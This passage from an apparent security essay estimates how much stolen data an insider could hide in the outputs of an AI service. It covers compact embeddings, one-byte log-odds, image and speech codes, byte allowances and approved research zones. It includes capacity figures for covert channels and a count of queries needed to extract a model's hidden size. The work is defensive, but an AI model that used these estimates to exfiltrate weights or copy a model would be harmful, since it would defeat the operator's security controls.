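|---|---|---|
| 1,024 four-byte numbers | 4,096 | 100% |
| 1,024 one-byte numbers | 1,024 | 97% |
| 256 four-byte numbers | 1,024 | 86% |
| 1,024 one-bit numbers | 128 | 92.5%, or 96% with full-precision queries |
| 512 one-bit numbers | 64 | 91% with full-precision queries |

The rows for shortened vectors come from Mixedbread's *64 bytes per embedding, yee-haw*, so they are a vendor's figures for its own product. For this model, reducing precision works better than dropping numbers, since 128 bytes of one-bit numbers beat 1,024 bytes of fewer, full-precision numbers. That suggests the 384-byte version of the 3,072-number vector would search better than the 256-byte one, but none of these tests covers a vector of that length at one bit. Models also differ widely. In Hugging Face's tests, e5-base-v2 kept only 75 per cent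 of its score at one bit, because it used only part of the space available to its vectors.

Customers can recover much of the loss by rescoring, which means using the small vectors to find a shortlist and more precise ones to sort it. Tateno's one-bit vectors lost only 0.93 points after rescoring the top 100 results, and the one-byte vectors lost 0.09. But he rescored with the original unrounded vectors, which somebody has to store. If the customer stores them, the server has already sent them and the operator hasn't reduced its output. Hugging Face's version fits a cap better because it keeps the documents at one bit per dimension and uses the full vector only for the query. The 10 million documents would then take 3.8 GB instead of 123 GB, and each search would add 12 KB.

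The operator also has to shorten or round the vectors before they leave the server. If a customer downloads 12 KB of vector data and then compresses it on his own machine, he saves storage, but all 12 KB still count against the output cap. Mixedbread's API can return one-bit vectors directly.

A thief inside the server can hide at most 384 bytes in a vector with one bit per dimension, even by replacing all of it. Under the earlier assumptions, a full-length embedding could hide about 5 KB even with a checker. A customer who wants to copy the embedding model also gets much less from each one-bit vector, so they will need more queries.

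Logprobs can shrink even further. The top-20 list for a 500-token reply takes 70 KB, but a customer who only wants to know the model's confidence needs one value per token in the reply. The text already identifies those tokens, so at one byte each the values take 500 bytes.

The usual rounding would ruin them for this purpose. At one decimal place, every probability above about 95 per cent has a logprob that rounds to 0.0, so the bank could not tell 96 per cent from 99.99. Log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), would avoid the problem:

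| Probability | Logprob, one decimal | Log-odds, one decimal |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | −0.1 | 2.9 |
| 99% | 0.0 | 4.6 |
| 99.99% | 0.0 | 9.2 |

One byte covers log-odds from −12.8 to 12.7 in steps of 0.1. Log-odds also make checking easier, because a rounding error of a given size in a token's logit shifts its log-odds by the same amount whatever the probability. If 2 per cent of values lie close enough to a rounding boundary to be ambiguous, as estimated earlier, about ten bits could be hidden in the 500 values. The customer loses the alternative tokens at each position, which matter for ranking several labels and for distillation.

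### Sending compact codes and decoding them outside

Some image generators first write a picture as a series of codes, each pointing to an entry in a fixed list of visual patterns. A separate network, called a decoder, then turns the codes into pixels. If the list has 16,384 entries, each code takes 14 bits, so a picture made of 1,024 codes takes 1.8 KB, compared with 3.1 MB for an uncompressed 1024×1024 image. The operator could keep the generator inside the boundary and run the decoder outside.

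Real systems use more codes than that for a picture of this size. The open model Emu3.5 uses 1,024 tokens for a 512×512 picture, so a 1024×1024 picture at the same density would need 4,096. OpenAI's older image models used 4,160 tokens at high quality. At 14 bits each, those 4,160 tokens take up 7.3 KB, which is four times the first estimate but still about 200 times smaller than a 1.5 MB file.

Speech and video have tokenizers too. Mimi, a speech codec from the French laboratory Kyutai, turns each second of sound into 100 codes of 11 bits, or about 8 KB a minute. Meta's EnCodec takes between 11 and 180 KB a minute, depending on the quality setting. NVIDIA's Cosmos includes a video tokenizer that uses one 16-bit code for each block of 16×16 pixels over eight frames, or about 216 KB for ten seconds at 720p.

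| Output | Uncompressed | Ordinary compressed file | Codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1024×1024 image | 3.1 MB | 1.5 MB | 7.3 KB |
| One minute of speech | 2.9 MB | 480 KB | 8 KB |
| Ten seconds of 720p video | 664 MB | 4 MB | 216 KB |

These figures apply only to generators that write codes, such as Emu3.5 and Moshi, Kyutai's speech model, which uses Mimi. Diffusion models work on a grid of ordinary numbers called a latent. Stable Diffusion XL's latent for a 1024×1024 image has 65,536 numbers, or 131 KB at two bytes each, which is not much smaller than a well-compressed JPEG. For video, the latent can be larger than the finished file. Wan 2.1, an open video model from Alibaba, would need about 13.8 million numbers for ten seconds at 720p, or 28 MB, seven times the size of the compressed clip. An operator with such a model should decode and compress the video on its own servers. OpenAI bills its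 image models by the token, which is consistent with a generator that writes codes but doesn't prove that it uses one.

The same approach works for full logits. If a trusted machine outside holds the model's last layer, it can rebuild 200 MB of logits from 4 MB of hidden vectors, as described earlier.

The machines outside are easier for a thief to reach, so the operator has to accept that the decoder may be stolen, as with the weaker model that decompresses text. An ordinary image or speech decoder is a small network, and someone who steals it can turn codes into pictures or speech but can't generate the codes. Some designs, however, leave much of the fine detail to a large decoder, and a company that sells picture quality might not accept losing it.

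The smaller stream may also be hard to compress much below 7.3 KB, because the next patch of a picture is much harder to predict than the next word of a text. If an accomplice requests the image, it doesn't have to be a real picture, so a thief could use every code to carry stolen data.

Even so, the thief is worse off than with ordinary files. If a tenth of a 1.5 MB file can carry hidden data, each picture can hide 150 KB, 20 times the size of the whole code stream. The decoder makes the pixels, so the thief can't hide anything in them beyond what the codes contain. In the example service, 5 million images a day would come to 36 GB as codes instead of 7.5 TB as files. The theft would take 23 hours instead of 2.8 with plain text, and 7.4 days instead of about three hours with compressed text.

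### Separate allowances and approved access

Some customers will still need the full version of a feature. The operator can give each feature its own daily allowance, so that a surge in one cannot use up the bytes reserved for another. The next table shows such allowances for the example service, assuming that 10 per cent of its replies include logprobs and that it also returns 100 million embeddings a day.

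| Feature | Daily use | Allowance, ordinary form | Allowance, compact form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 495 million replies | 990 GB | 99 GB, compressed |
| Images | 5 million | 7.5 TB | 36 GB, as codes |
| Logprobs | 50 million replies | 3.5 TB, top 20 | 25 GB, chosen token in one byte |
| Embeddings | 100 million | 1.2 TB | 38 GB, one bit per number |
| **Total** | | **13.2 TB** | **199 GB** |
| **Time to copy 1 TB** | | **1.8 hours** | **5 days** |

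Separate allowances, like separate caps for each site, help only against a thief who controls only some of the servers. A thief confined to the embedding service in its compact form could send out 38 GB a day, so a terabyte would take 26 days. An allowance also makes refusals predictable, since customers who exceed the logprobs allowance lose logprobs for the day while everyone else's text continues. Google appears to have run something like this, since one of its customers reported a daily maximum on logprobs.

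Limits for each customer work differently. If a thief has to collect stolen data through A accounts, and each account may receive L bytes a day, then

days = W / (A · L)

Brown and colleagues assume that a thief controls 200,000 accounts. If each account is limited to 1 MB a day, he can extract a terabyte in five days. If the limit is 100 KB a day, enough for fifty ordinary replies, he needs 50 days. Most people who chat with a model would never notice such a limit, but a company that sends millions of requests through the API would exceed it within minutes. The operator would have to grant exceptions, and the thief would then try to acquire an account with one. This calculation also fails if he can read other customers' replies as they leave the server.

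Full logits are too large for any ordinary allowance. RAND's example of 1 GB a month for each researcher would cover five 500-token replies with full logits. In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt proposes having approved researchers work in the separate zone described earlier, with one limit on what enters it from the inner data centre and another on what leaves it. He would even subsidise heavy users among outside customers to work there, if their results don't need to leave the zone.

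When data must pass through two limits in a row, the tighter one determines how long a theft over the network takes. Suppose the inner centre may send 100 TB a day to the researchers' zone, enough for half a million replies with full logits, and that zone may send 10 GB a day to the outside world. A thief who controls both could move a terabyte of weights into the researchers' zone in 15 minutes, but would need 100 days to get it out. During those 100 days, the weights would be in a building where people come and go, and one of them could carry the weights out on a disk.

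Approval also has to provide nearly all the protection against model extraction. Finding a hidden size of 4,096 takes slightly more than 4,096 sets of full logits, so nine 500-token replies, or 1.8 GB, should be enough. Any useful allowance would be at least that large, so the operator has to decide whether it trusts the researcher and put the terms in a contract.

The last table shows how these designs perform against both adversaries. "Deployed" means that at least one company offers or has offered the design, "published" means that someone has proposed it in print, and "untested" means that only the arithmetic above supports it.

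| Design | Thief inside the server | Customer copying the model | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, counts and ranked lists computed inside | A few bits to 66 bytes per result | Learns little per query | Aggregation published; these versions untested |
| Managed search in place of embeddings | Vectors need not leave | Gets no vectors to copy | Deployed |
| Reasoning stored inside under an identifier | Removes up to 53 KB that only a key-holder can check | Loses the reasoning steps | Published |
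| Shortened embeddings | Up to 12 times fewer bytes | Slightly slower | Deployed |
| One-bit embeddings | At most 384 bytes each | Slower, still possible | Deployed |
| One-byte log-odds for chosen tokens | At most 500 bytes per reply, about ten bits if checked | Slower, still possible | Untested |
| Image, speech and video codes decoded outside | 19 to 200 times fewer bytes than ordinary files | No protection, sees the same media | Untested |
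| Logits rebuilt outside from hidden vectors | 50 times fewer bytes | No protection, and the last layer sits outside | Untested |
| Allowance for each feature | Helps against a partial break-in | Slows bulk collection | Deployed for logprobs |
| Byte limit for each customer | Slows collection through accounts | Slows distillation, which can use many accounts | Untested; published for tokens |
| Research zone beside the servers | Keeps bulk data behind a second limit | Depends on whom the operator approves | Published |
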